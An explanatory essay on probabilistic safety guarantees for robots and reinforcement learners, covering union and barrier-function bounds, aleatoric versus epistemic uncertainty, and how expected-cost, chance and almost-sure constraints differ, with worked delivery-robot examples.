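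Ono and colleagues extended the approach to dynamic programming in 2015. According to Wachi and colleagues, this extension replaced the joint constraint with a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. Control researchers still use the union bound. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) divides a joint constraint in the same way and chooses the shares while the system runs. In *A learning-based approach to stochastic optimal control under reach-avoid constraint* (2024), Ni and Kamgarpour object that the approximation is conservative and that good shares are hard to find. Their method avoids shares by adding a record of past failure to the state.

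### Runs without an end

Suppose a system has no fixed horizon and, after every safe history, the next step fails with probability at least p > 0. The same multiplication as before now gives an upper bound of (1 − p)^H on the probability of surviving H steps. This bound tends to zero as H grows, so an unbounded run cannot satisfy any permitted failure probability ξ below 1.

*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives a simple example. At each step, a controller chooses a position on a line, and the system adds standard normal noise. Positions between −1 and 1 are safe. The controller's best choice is 0, and even then it fails with probability about 0.32 at every step, so the chance of surviving ten steps is about 2%.

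The robot can be certain to fall eventually even if the risk of each step shrinks towards zero. Let p_t be the smallest risk of step t over all safe histories. Since 1 − x ≤ e^(−x), the probability of surviving H steps is at most e^(−(p₁ + … + p_H)), which tends to zero as H grows if the sum of the risks is infinite. For example, if the risk of step t is exactly 1/(t + 1), the probability of surviving H steps is 1/(H + 1), so the robot eventually falls with probability one. If the risk is 1/(t + 1)², the probability of surviving never drops below one half.

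A designer can keep the risk of an unbounded run below ξ by giving step t the share 6ξ/(π²t²), the same series that Khezeli and Bitar use to divide their bandit learner's statistical error. The shrinking shares work for their learner because more data narrow its confidence sets. More data don't reduce the wind, so the robot has to keep moving away from the edge. With Gaussian noise and ξ = 0.05, the margin is about 1.9 standard deviations at the first step, 5.4 at the thousandth and 7.5 at the millionth, and it eventually exceeds the width of any fixed ledge.

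Mestres and colleagues state that a system with unbounded noise leaves the safe set in finite time with probability one, but this requires a further condition, such as a bounded safe set in which the noise can always push the system out. For example, a robot walking steadily away from a cliff across open country may face unbounded gusts, but its risk at each step falls so quickly with distance that it has a positive chance of never going over.

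*Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem by requiring that, whenever the system is in a safe state, it remains safe for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − α. These guarantees compound just as per-step guarantees do. With α = 0.05, the probability of staying safe over 100 consecutive stretches of T steps is only guaranteed to be at least 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

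### Barrier functions

A limit on the risk after every safe history has to cover the worst safe state, even if the system hardly ever visits it. Suppose the robot sways on a wider ledge with no gusts. It starts in the middle, 100 mm from either edge, and takes 1,000 steps, each moving it 1 mm to the left or right with equal probability. When it is 1 mm from an edge, its next step takes it over with probability 1/2. Everywhere else, the next step carries no risk. So p must be at least 1/2, which makes the bound 1 − (1 − p)^H practically 1, although the true probability of reaching an edge is about 0.3%.

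A barrier function gives a better bound by measuring how close the system is to danger. It assigns a number B(s) to each state s and satisfies three conditions:

- B(s) is never negative.
- B(s) is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B after the next step is at most c higher than its current value, for some constant c ≥ 0.

The probability of reaching an unsafe state within H steps is then at most B(s₀) + cH, where s₀ is the starting state. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) proves a bound of this form. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) traces the method to Kushner in 1967 and to Steinhardt and Tedrake in 2012.

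We can prove the bound by stopping the trajectory when it first reaches an unsafe state, or after H steps if it never does. The expected value of B rises by at most c at each step before stopping, so at the stopping time it is at most B(s₀) + cH. At that time, B is at least 1 if the trajectory has failed and at least 0 otherwise, so its expected value is at least the probability of failure. The probability of failure is therefore at most B(s₀) + cH.

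For the swaying robot, let x be its distance from the middle in millimetres and set B = x²/10,000, which is 0 in the middle and 1 at either edge. One step changes x² to (x + 1)² or (x − 1)², with an average of x² + 1, so c = 1/10,000. The bound for 1,000 steps is 10%. The union bound is looser even with exact marginal probabilities, because if the sway continued unchanged beyond the edges, the probabilities of being at or past an edge at each of the 1,000 steps would add up to about 23%.

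The barrier bound is tighter than the union bound here because it uses the average movement towards danger, so a few risky states near the edge don't determine the result, and because it counts a trajectory once even if it would spend many steps past the edge. Neither advantage applies on the original ledge, where the natural choice is B = 0 while the robot is on the ledge and B = 1 after a fall. Then c = p, and the bound is Hp again.

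The term cH grows with the horizon. With ξ = 0.05, the certificate for the swaying robot covers only 500 steps. *Making Task Abstractions Executable* (2026) uses a similar quadratic function to bound a controller's error over a whole task, assuming only that the noise has mean zero and bounded covariance. The bound on the squared error grows linearly with H, so for a long task the bound on the error itself grows roughly like √H. The paper calls this bound conservative.

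If c = 0, the bound is B(s₀) for every horizon, including an infinite one. The values of B along the trajectory then form a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. Suppose a robot on open ground is y steps from a cliff. It moves one step away with probability 0.6 and one step closer with probability 0.4. With B = (2/3)^y, the expected next value is

0.6 · (2/3)^(y+1) + 0.4 · (2/3)^(y−1) = (2/3)^y

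so c = 0. A robot that starts ten steps from the cliff has at most a 1.7% chance of ever going over. No such function with B(s₀) < 1 can exist if the risk stays above some positive p after every safe history, because the robot would then have to fail eventually.

### Sharper bounds

Letting the permitted rise depend on the state can tighten the bound. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) uses a condition of this kind, which Kushner had studied earlier, and reports tighter bounds in its experiments than an earlier method with a constant rise. Cosner and colleagues describe a version with a safety score h that is at most 1 everywhere and negative in unsafe states. If the expected next score is at least α times the current score, for some α between 0 and 1, the probability of failure within H steps is at most 1 − α^H · h(s₀). The same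 proof works if unsafe states score zero. Giving the delivery robot a score of 1 on the ledge and 0 after a fall makes α = 1 − p, and the bound becomes 1 − (1 − p)^H, which is the exact failure probability.

The main result of Cosner and colleagues uses more information about the noise. It applies Freedman's inequality, which takes account of the variance of each step and the largest possible jump towards danger. Let m be the starting distance from the unsafe region, and let v be the sum of the variances over all H steps, both measured in units of the largest jump. If the expected distance never falls from one step to the next, the probability of failure is at most

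e^m · (v/(m + v))^(m + v)

For the swaying robot, the largest jump is 1 mm, so m = 100 and v = 1,000 for each edge. The bound is 0.8% per edge and 1.6% for both together. The quadratic barrier function gives 10%, and the true value is about 0.3%.

Cosner and colleagues prove that their bound is tighter than the older one when the total variance is small relative to the starting distance and the largest jump, and the starting distance is not too close to its maximum. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The new bound also applies to safety scores with no upper limit, such as a walking robot's distance from an obstacle. They tested that case in 5,000 simulated trials. In separate simulations of a one-dimensional system over up to 400 steps, the bound stayed above the observed failure rates, in some cases well above them.

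*k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) changes the barrier conditions themselves. It combines several functions and relaxes the requirement that the expected value never rise from one step to the next. This can allow simpler functions and give better guarantees, though not every combination helps.

If the state space is small, these approximations are unnecessary because dynamic programming can compute the failure probability exactly. It starts with a value of 1 for unsafe states and 0 for safe ones, then works backwards H times, each time replacing the value of every safe state with the average over its possible next states. The swaying robot has only 199 safe positions, so the calculation is easy. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) shows that barrier functions give upper bounds on the values this calculation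 would produce at each stage. Barrier functions are most useful when there are too many states to go through one by one.

A high upper bound on the probability of failure doesn't prove that a system is dangerous, because a different barrier function might give a smaller one. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* therefore derives upper bounds on the probability that a discrete-time system stays safe, which give a minimum probability of failure.

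## Does the failure probability describe the learner's knowledge or the world's randomness?

The ledge calculations took p = 0.001 as a known fact about the wind and the stones, but a real robot has only an estimate of p. So when an engineer calls a robot "safe with probability 99%", the remaining 1% can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness, such as gusts, and would remain even if the robot knew its surroundings perfectly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, as when the designers have guessed the parcel's weight wrongly. Modares (2022) notes in *Data-driven Safe Control of Uncertain Linear Systems Under Aleatory Uncertainty* that more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

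### Two worlds with the same risk per step

In world A, every step fails with probability 0.01, independently of the others. In world B, the learner's model is right with probability 0.99. No step fails if the model is right, and every step fails if it is wrong.

In both worlds, a single step has a 1% chance of failing. Over 100 steps, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%, in world A. In world B it is still 1%, because the trajectory fails only if the model is wrong, and then it fails at the first step.

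World B resembles the miscalibrated sensor, where all failures share one cause. Here the cause is the learner's own mistake, so experience can reveal it. After one safe step in world B, the learner knows that its model is right and that the remaining steps carry no risk. In world A, the hundredth step is exactly as dangerous as the first. An engineer could therefore find out whether the ledge is safe in world B by sending a cheap dummy one step along it, but would learn almost nothing from the same test in world A.

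If a failure doesn't end the run, both worlds have an average of one failed step in 100. World A spreads these failures over many trajectories, while world B concentrates them in one trajectory out of a hundred.

Most real cases lie between the two. Suppose the delivery robot assigns equal probability to p = 0.0001 and p = 0.0019, so the average is 0.001. On a ledge of 1,000 steps, it falls with probability 9.5% in the first case and 85.1% in the second, so its overall risk is 47.3%. A designer who put the average p = 0.001 into the formula for independent steps would get 63.2%. Averaging p first never understates the risk of such a trajectory, because (1 − p)^H is a convex function of p.

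*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes static from resampled models of an unknown transition probability. In a static model the probability is drawn once and stays fixed, while in a resampled model it is drawn again at every step. In the paper's example, a system stays in its starting state at each step with an unknown probability X, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability of still being there after ten steps is 1/11 if X is static and 1/1,024 if it is resampled. World B has a static model, and resampling that model at every step would turn it into world A.

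### A guarantee with one probability inside another

A guarantee that keeps the two kinds of uncertainty apart needs two probabilities:

P_data( P_world(trajectory is unsafe) ≤ ξ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over the gusts on a future trip, with the policy held fixed, and the outer one is over the data the learner used to compute that policy. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the policy's chance of an unsafe trajectory is at most ξ. For 100 steps, world A has δ = 0 and ξ = 0.634, and world B has δ = 0.01 and ξ = 0.

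Now suppose that the robot makes K trips, and that with probability at least 1 − δ its confidence sets are right on all of them. There are two ways for something to go wrong:

- The confidence sets are wrong at some point. This has probability at most δ.
- A trajectory is unsafe although the confidence set at the start of that trip was right. For any one trip this has probability at most ξ, because the policy meets the limit whenever the set behind it is right. By the union bound, it has probability at most Kξ over all K trips.

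Adding the two gives

P(at least one unsafe trajectory in K episodes) ≤ δ + Kξ

The confidence error enters once and the world's chance enters K times. The table shows what follows when the same two numbers change places.

| Episodes K | δ = 0.01, ξ = 0.001 | δ = 0.001, ξ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| 100 | 11.0% | over 100%, so no guarantee |

A single event has to cover all the episodes for δ to enter the bound only once, as the ellipsoids of Safe-LUCB cover all its rounds. If the learner instead has a separate confidence level δ for each episode, the bound is K(δ + ξ).

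The bound also limits only the probability that at least one trip fails, not the number of trips that fail. If the confidence sets are wrong, every trip may fail, so the expected number of unsafe trips can be as high as about K(δ + ξ). An operator can avoid most of these failures by retiring the robot after its first fall, but otherwise δ has to be counted once per trip.

The inner probability in a nested guarantee may cover only one step rather than the whole trajectory. Modares designs controllers for linear systems whose noise has an unknown covariance, which the learner estimates from samples. With confidence 1 − δ over the samples, the controller keeps the state in the safe set at the next step with at least a chosen probability. Modares multiplies the step probabilities over time and notes that the risk can become unacceptable over many steps, but argues that planning horizons are generally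 finite. At a step risk of 0.001, a trajectory of 1,000 steps could fail with probability 63.2%, the same as the ledge, and a confidence error of δ = 0.01 would add at most one percentage point.

### A safe mean and an unsafe outcome

Safe bandit algorithms usually have the outer probability but not the inner one, because they limit only the mean cost of an action. The cost in any given round can still exceed that limit.

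Suppose an action has a mean cost of 0.9, the limit is 1, and each round adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The action counts as safe because its mean cost is within the limit. But the limit is one standard deviation above the mean, so the cost exceeds it in about 15.9% of rounds. This would happen even if the learner knew the mean exactly and δ were zero. An action with a mean cost of exactly 1 also counts as safe, and its cost exceeds the limit half the time.

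Whether this is a problem depends on the kind of harm. If costs add up, noise in different rounds largely cancels. Over 100 rounds with independent noise, the action above has a mean total cost of 90 with a standard deviation of 1, so the total practically never exceeds 100. But as with the running totals of conservative bandits, this cancellation doesn't help if each round has its own limit.

A designer who knows the noise can correct for it by lowering the limit on the mean. To keep at most 1% of rounds above 1, the mean must be at most 0.767. To keep all 1,000 rounds below 1 with probability 95%, the mean must be at most about 0.611. Yes-or-no failures need no correction, since their mean is already the failure probability. Guarantees for constrained MDPs also often combine a confidence level with an expected cost.

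### Unknown payloads and whole operations

A robot that has to learn its own dynamics, meaning how its commands change its position and speed, faces both kinds of uncertainty. In *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020) study robots that handle unfamiliar payloads, such as one that assists astronauts in space. They point out that earlier methods typically place a separate chance constraint on each time step, which doesn't ensure that the whole operation is safe with probability 1 − δ. They consider this a particular problem when the task's length isn't known beforehand, because the designer then can't divide δ equally among the steps.

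The payload also keeps the same mass throughout the operation, so the errors it causes at different steps are related. Lew and colleagues criticise another method for replacing the unknown parameters with Brownian motion, whose changes at different times are independent. With that method, the robot plans as if its payload had a slightly different mass at every moment, which is another form of Benyamine and colleagues' resampling.

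Their own method works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the designers train a neural network on trajectories from many systems with different parameters, such as different payloads. The prediction is linear in the weights of the network's last layer.
2. During operation, the robot updates only these weights. It computes an ellipsoid that contains the true weights at all times, with high probability. The proof adapts the confidence bounds used for linear bandits.
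3. For a planned sequence of commands, it computes all the states that it could reach with any weights in the ellipsoid and any possible noise. It accepts the plan only if all of them are safe.
4. If no acceptable plan reaches the goal, the robot makes an exploratory trip that ends in a region where a known controller can keep it safe. The new data shrink the ellipsoid, and the robot tries again.

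With probability at least 1 − δ, the robot satisfies all constraints at all times, however long it operates, so ξ in the nested guarantee is zero. ξ can be zero only because the noise is bounded, so a plan can allow for all of it. With Gaussian gusts, every state would be reachable and no plan would pass step 3. The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the true dynamics exactly and that its initial uncertainty is wide enough.

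The δ in this theorem bounds the probability of failure with one payload. Lew and colleagues assume that each episode brings new parameters, drawn at random, and half of δ covers the chance that the new payload lies outside the range the trained model predicts. A robot that carries the same payload through one year-long episode has a total risk of at most δ. If it carries K different payloads, the union bound gives a total risk of at most Kδ. Uncertainty about the mass is thus epistemic within an episode but aleatoric across episodes.

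### A probability for the wind and a range for the mass

Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probabilities Are Not Enough* that some unknowns should not be given probabilities. Their example is a drone whose mass is between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. Weather data can supply a probability distribution for the wind, but nobody has information about how likely each mass is. They therefore look for a controller that, for every mass in the range, works with at least a stated probability over the wind.

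To find one, they divide the drone's positions and speeds into regions and treat each region as a state of an MDP. The probability of moving from one region to another is uncertain, so they bound it by an interval. For each recorded sample of the noise, the program computes a box containing every possible next state for masses in the range. The share of boxes entirely inside a region gives the lower end of the interval, and the share that touch it gives the upper end. The program then widens the interval to allow for sampling error. Dynamic programming finds the policy with the highest probability of success under the least favourable probabilities within the intervals.

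With a chosen confidence over the noise samples, the drone's probability of reaching its goal safely is at least the computed value for every mass in the range.

In this method, the designer can greatly increase confidence with a modest increase in samples. The allowance for sampling error at the upper end of an interval is √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), where N is the number of samples and β is the permitted probability that this end is wrong. With N = 20,000, the allowance is 0.011 for β = 0.01 and 0.019 for β = 0.000001. To reduce β from one in a hundred to one in a million without widening the interval, the designer needs only three times as many samples.

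Badings and colleagues tested the effect of the unknown mass by simulating a drone with almost no wind. The drone had to reach a given position within 12 steps while staying below a maximum speed. They compared the robust controller with one designed for a mass of exactly 1 kg. When the true mass was at the edge of the range, the 1 kg controller's probability of success was lower than its calculated guarantee from 6% of the starting states. The robust controller's guarantee held from all of them, even for masses well outside the range. The 6% is the share of starting states where the guarantee failed, not a crash rate, but it shows that a model with probabilities for the noise alone can overestimate the probability of success.

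### A filter that separates two variances

A neural network has no mass parameter whose range a designer could write down. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case. A predictive safety filter checks each action that a reinforcement learning agent proposes. It looks for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposal, stays safe for several steps and ends in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe. The agent then takes the first action of that sequence.

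The filter, called UPSi, predicts with an ensemble of neural networks, each of which gives a mean and a variance for the next state. It estimates two quantities from them:

- The aleatoric variance is the harmonic mean of the variances that the networks predict.
- The epistemic variance measures how far the networks' predicted means lie from their weighted average.

For a single state variable, the filter then computes the ratio

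G = aleatoric variance / (aleatoric variance + epistemic variance)

which is near 1 when the networks agree and near 0 when they disagree strongly. If the aleatoric variance is 0.04 and the epistemic variance 0.01, G is 0.8. If the epistemic variance is 0.16, G is 0.2. The filter accepts a plan only if G stays above a threshold along the whole way. (The paper writes this threshold as ξ, which has nothing to do with the chance level ξ used here.)

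Within the region where G is high enough, the filter adds up only the aleatoric variance from step to step, so the learner's ignorance adds no further noise to the prediction. That ignorance limits where the robot may go, and the permitted region grows as data arrive.

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the predicted sets contain all the states the real system can reach. They assume that the noise is bounded and that, wherever G is high, the ensemble has no bias and doesn't underestimate the noise. These assumptions take the place of the failure probability δ in other guarantees. The theorem gives no probability that they fail, and networks trained on the same data can all make the same error. Because G is a ratio, the filter also allows much larger model errors where the noise is greater. With a threshold of 0.8, it allows an epistemic variance of up to 0.01 where the aleatoric variance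 is 0.04, but up to 1 where the aleatoric variance is 4. On standard benchmarks, a simplified version of the filter made exploration substantially safer than earlier neural-network filters did, and performed about as well as ordinary model-based learning.

### One number for both

A Bayesian can merge the two uncertainties. The learner assigns a probability to each possible model in the light of the data, computes the risk of a trajectory under each model, and takes the average:

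merged risk = Σ P(model | data) · P(trajectory is unsafe | model)

There is a good case for merging the two probabilities into a single limit. Someone deciding about a single step has no reason to treat worlds A and B differently, because the chance of harm is 1% in both. Merging also gives the right answer for long trajectories if the learner computes the risk of the whole trajectory under each model before averaging over models. Over 100 steps, the merged risk is then 63.4% in world A and 1% in world B. The error arises when a designer merges the risk of each step first and then compounds the result as if the steps were independent. With a single limit, the designer also doesn't have to make an arbitrary decision about how to divide the permitted risk between δ and ξ.

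The case depends on having credible probabilities for the models, and Badings and colleagues deny having them for the mass of their drone. Even with such probabilities, the merged number leaves out information a designer would want.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 robots with the same learned model, and each robot takes one step. The merged risk per robot is 1% in both worlds. In world A, about ten robots fall, and the company needs a wider ledge or a different route. In world B, there is a 99% chance that none fall and a 1% chance that all do, so the company should test the model before it deploys the fleet.

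A low merged risk also gives only a weak bound on the true risk. By Markov's inequality, if the average risk over models is m, the probability that the true risk is at least ξ can be as high as m/ξ. For example, a merged risk of 1% is compatible with a 10% chance that every trip carries a 10% risk. To conclude from the merged risk alone that the true risk is below 1% with probability at least 99%, the designer needs a merged risk of at most 0.01%. A bound on the true risk gives a tighter bound on the merged risk, since a policy whose true risk is at most ξ with probability 1 − δ has a merged risk of at most δ + ξ.

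A learner can also merge the two uncertainties without a Bayesian model. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration* (Marques and Berenson, 2024) uses conformal prediction, which compares a model's predictions with a set of observed transitions and uses the errors to draw a region around the next prediction. The region contains the true next state with probability at least 1 − α, but this probability is taken over both the calibration data and the new outcome.

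Suppose the learner has 99 calibration errors and α = 0.01. The simplest version of the method then makes the region just large enough to cover the largest of the 99 errors. The region misses 1% of the time on average over all possible calibration sets. But with probability 0.98⁹⁹, or 13.5%, all 99 errors are among the smallest 98% of possible errors, and the region then misses more than 2% of the time. The robot keeps using the same region, so an unlucky calibration set affects every later step.

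The average can also hide poor predictions in states that the calibration data rarely cover, so Marques and Berenson calibrate separately in different parts of the state-action space. Exact coverage at every state and action is impossible with finite data unless the prediction region includes every possible outcome. Their safety constraint applies to each step of a plan separately, so the risk accumulates over the horizon.

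Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, look for the policy with the largest value y such that, with probability at least 1 − ε over the possible models, the expected total reward is at least y. This criterion takes a percentile over the models and an average over the world's randomness. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) accordingly describes it as aversion to epistemic risk. The criterion has the same formula as value-at-risk, a quantile of possible losses or returns. But according to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), value-at-risk typically concerns the randomness that remains when the model is known, so a reader can't tell from the name alone which uncertainty a limit covers.

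For cost, the criterion could require that, with 99% probability over the models, the expected number of falls per trip is at most d. For the delivery robot, which can fall only once per trip, this is a nested guarantee with ξ = d. The outer probability is taken over the possible models given the observed data, whereas a confidence level is taken over the data that a fixed true model might have produced.

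The percentile criterion is NP-hard to optimise in general. Delage and Mannor give an approximation whose error shrinks like 1/√(εN), where N is the number of observed transitions for the least-observed state-action pair. Averaging over static models is also NP-hard, as Benyamine and colleagues note, but dynamic programming can solve the problem easily if the models are resampled at every step. This gives a designer a computational reason to choose resampling, even though the resulting policy treats a fixed gap in the robot's knowledge as new randomness at every step.

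## How do expected-cost, chance and almost-sure constraints differ?

Suppose the designers know the wind and the payload exactly, so no epistemic uncertainty remains. They still can't predict how any trip will end, and they have to decide which random outcomes are acceptable. They could limit the average harm over many trips, the share of trips with too much harm, or the harm on every trip.

### The three definitions

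Let C be the total cost of a trajectory, c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_H, a_H), and let d be the budget. The constraints are:

- Expected-cost constraint: E[C] ≤ d
- Chance constraint: P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − ξ
- Almost-sure constraint: P(C ≤ d) = 1

The expectation and the probabilities cover all the randomness in a trip, including any random choices by the policy. The almost-sure constraint is the chance constraint with ξ = 0.

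Many safety rules concern unsafe states instead of an accumulating cost. Let N be the number of steps that a trajectory spends in unsafe states. If a step costs 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, C is equal to N, and the same three constraints become:

- Expected number of unsafe steps: E[N] ≤ d
- Joint chance constraint: P(N = 0) ≥ 1 − ξ
- Almost-sure constraint: P(N = 0) = 1

The chance and almost-sure constraints now have a budget of zero, because a single unsafe step counts as a failure. When d = 0, the expected-cost constraint is equivalent to the almost-sure one, because the number of unsafe steps is never negative and so can average zero only if it is zero with probability one.

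For the delivery robot, the expected-cost and chance constraints are equivalent because it can fall only once per trip. Crossing a 100-step ledge carries a 9.5% risk of falling, so under either constraint, a limit of 0.01 allows the robot to take the ledge on about one trip in ten. The almost-sure constraint allows only the detour, because a robot that chose at random at the fork would fall less often but could still fall.

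### Four policies

When the cost of a bad trajectory can vary, a policy can satisfy one of these constraints and violate another. The table shows which constraints each of four policies satisfies when d = 1 and ξ = 0.05.

| Policy | Cost of a trajectory | E[C] | P(C > 1) | Expected-cost | Chance | Almost-sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 1 | 1 | 0% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | 100 in 1% of trajectories, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
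| C | 1.9 in half of trajectories, otherwise 0 | 0.95 | 50% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| D | 1,000 in 1% of trajectories, otherwise 0 | 10 | 1% | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Any policy that satisfies the almost-sure constraint also satisfies the other two, because a cost that never exceeds 1 can't average more than 1. But the expected-cost and chance constraints don't imply each other. Policy C goes over budget on every second trip, but its average is acceptable because the trips that cost nothing bring it down. Policy D rarely goes over budget, but when it does, the cost is large enough to raise the average to ten times the limit.

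Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that the problem with policy C is general. For any limit μ on average harm, any threshold τ above μ, and any probability α with ατ < μ, harm can stay within the average limit and still exceed τ with probability α. For example, under an average limit of 1, nearly 10% of trajectories could each do more than 10 units of harm.

Lu and Yi describe a chance constraint as stronger than an expected-cost constraint. It is stronger in that it limits how often trajectories go over budget, but it doesn't limit by how much, so it can't distinguish policy B from policy D.

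A constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits the size of the worst losses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines CVaR for rewards as the average over the worst share α of outcomes. For costs, the worst outcomes are the highest ones. The average cost over the worst 5% of trajectories is 1 for policy A, 20 for policy B, 1.9 for policy C and 200 for policy D, so a CVaR limit of 50 would accept policy B and reject policy D. If the CVaR at level ξ is at most d, the policy also satisfies the expected-cost constraint and the chance constraint.

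### Converting one constraint into another

A designer whose software handles only expected costs can still enforce a chance constraint by lowering the limit. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives

P(C > d) ≤ E[C]/d

so a policy with E[C] ≤ ξd goes over budget with probability at most ξ.

With d = 1 and ξ = 0.05, the average must then be at most 0.05. All four policies fail this test, including policy A, which never goes over budget. But no higher limit on the average would guarantee the chance constraint. With a limit of 0.06, for example, a policy whose cost is 1.05 in 5.7% of trajectories and zero in the rest would pass the test but violate the chance constraint.

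In the other direction, a chance constraint limits the expected cost only if the cost has a maximum, C_max. At least a share 1 − ξ of trajectories cost at most d, and the rest cost at most C_max, so

E[C] ≤ d + ξ(C_max − d)

For C_max = 1,000, the bound is 50.95, which is consistent with policy D's average of 10. At this C_max, a designer who wants to use a chance constraint to guarantee an average of at most 1 could reduce the budget to 0.5, but would then need ξ to be about 0.0005. If each step costs at most 1, C_max can be as large as H, so the bound loosens as trajectories get longer.

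The usual conversion for unsafe states limits the expected number of unsafe steps to ξ. The union bound ensures that this enforces the chance constraint, but it can be very conservative. If a robot enters an unsafe area on 1% of trips and stays there for 50 steps each time, its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.01 · 50 = 0.5. To enforce a 5% chance limit, the designer would cap this number at 0.05. The robot exceeds the cap by a factor of ten, although its 1% risk is only a fifth of the limit. In general, the expected number overstates the risk by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps on the trips that have any.

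Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this conversion to train a humanoid robot and a drone, although their theory also covers the chance constraint itself. In their experience, training directly on the chance constraint tended to stall, possibly because the signal is sparse, with each episode counted only as safe or unsafe. They instead use a cost that counts unsafe steps and falls as the robot moves further inside the safe region. On a simulated squatting task, the resulting policy was safer than those from two standard methods for expected-cost constraints. They also discount later steps, which helps training but weakens the guarantee.

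### How seven formulations are related

The survey by Wachi and colleagues proves which of its seven constraint formulations can replace which others. One formulation can be transformed into another if, for any choice of its limits, some choice of the other's limits permits exactly the same policies. A conservative approximation permits only some of the policies that the original constraint permits. In the table, c_h is the cost of step h and d_h is a limit on that step. The table omits the survey's discount factors.

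| Formulation | Constraint | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[C] ≤ d | Transforms into expected step costs |
| Expected number of unsafe steps | E[N] ≤ d | Transforms into expected total cost |
| Joint chance constraint | P(N ≥ 1) ≤ ξ | Has only a conservative approximation, through expected costs |
| Expected step costs | E[c_h] ≤ d_h for every h | Covers both expected totals |
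| Almost-sure total cost | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | Transforms into almost-sure step costs with varying limits |
| Almost-sure step costs, fixed limit | P(c_h ≤ d) = 1 for every h | Special case of varying limits |
| Almost-sure step costs, varying limits | P(c_h ≤ d_h) = 1 for every h | Covers both other almost-sure constraints |

The survey's methods for turning a limit on the total cost into limits on each step work only if the step limits can change with the policy's earlier costs. Suppose a trip has two steps and a budget of 1. One policy has expected costs of 0.2 and then 0.8, and another has 0.8 and then 0.2. Both stay within the budget. Fixed step limits would have to be at least 0.8 at each step to permit both policies, but they would then also permit a policy with an expected cost of 0.8 at each step, which totals 1.6 and exceeds the budget.

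Wachi and colleagues solve this by setting each step's limit to the remaining budget. For an almost-sure constraint, a robot can calculate this limit during the trip by subtracting its costs so far from d. Because costs are never negative, a trajectory that stays within the remaining budget at every step also stays within the total. For an expected-cost constraint, the limit is the average remaining budget over all the trajectories the policy might produce, which the robot can't observe on a single trip. The transformation is mathematically correct, but it doesn't let a designer write down the step limits in advance.

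*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) states that a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps can be transformed into almost-sure constraints on step costs, with varying limits. The later survey groups it with the expected-cost constraints instead, which seems better because a policy can meet a limit on the average even if some of its trajectories are unsafe. The 2023 paper also points out that almost-sure constraints on step costs give a conservative approximation of a chance constraint.

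### Which constraint suits which problem?

The main advantage of an expected-cost constraint is that it is easy to compute with. A policy's occupancy measure gives the probability, for each step, state and action, of being in that state at that step and taking that action. The expected total cost is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by the corresponding cost, so it is linear in the occupancy measure. Linear programming can therefore find the best policy for a known CMDP, as Lu and Yi note.

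The occupancy measure doesn't determine whether a policy meets a chance constraint. Suppose a trip has two steps and a single state, and the robot chooses at each step between an action that costs 0 and one that costs 1. Two policies both choose at random at the first step, but one repeats its choice at the second step and the other switches. Both take each action with probability 1/2 at each step, so they have the same occupancy measure and an expected total cost of 1. But the policy that repeats its choice costs 2 on half of its trips, while the one that switches always costs 1. If the constraint allows at most a 5% chance of exceeding a budget of 1, only the policy that switches satisfies it. For the occupancy measure to distinguish the two policies, the state must include a memory of past costs, which a designer can add.

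An expected-cost constraint also suits harms that people can add up and pay for. A company with a repair budget and a large fleet may have no reason to prefer policy A to policy B if it can afford an occasional bill of 100. The average cost is much less useful to someone who will make only one trip.

A chance constraint suits a mission that either succeeds or fails. Lu and Yi mention reliability requirements in energy systems, transport and financial markets. If a space probe is lost as soon as it hits a rock, it doesn't matter how hard it hits, so it is correct to treat policies B and D alike. But ignoring the size of a violation is a weakness if harm can keep accumulating. Once a delivery vehicle has exceeded its noise limit for the night, further noise makes no difference to whether a chance constraint is met. An optimiser may even allow unlimited harm in a share ξ of trajectories to earn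 more reward.

An almost-sure constraint is meant for irreversible harm. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover, where a single violation may be catastrophic. Safety on average is not enough in this case, because a mission with one rover has no other trips over which to average a loss.

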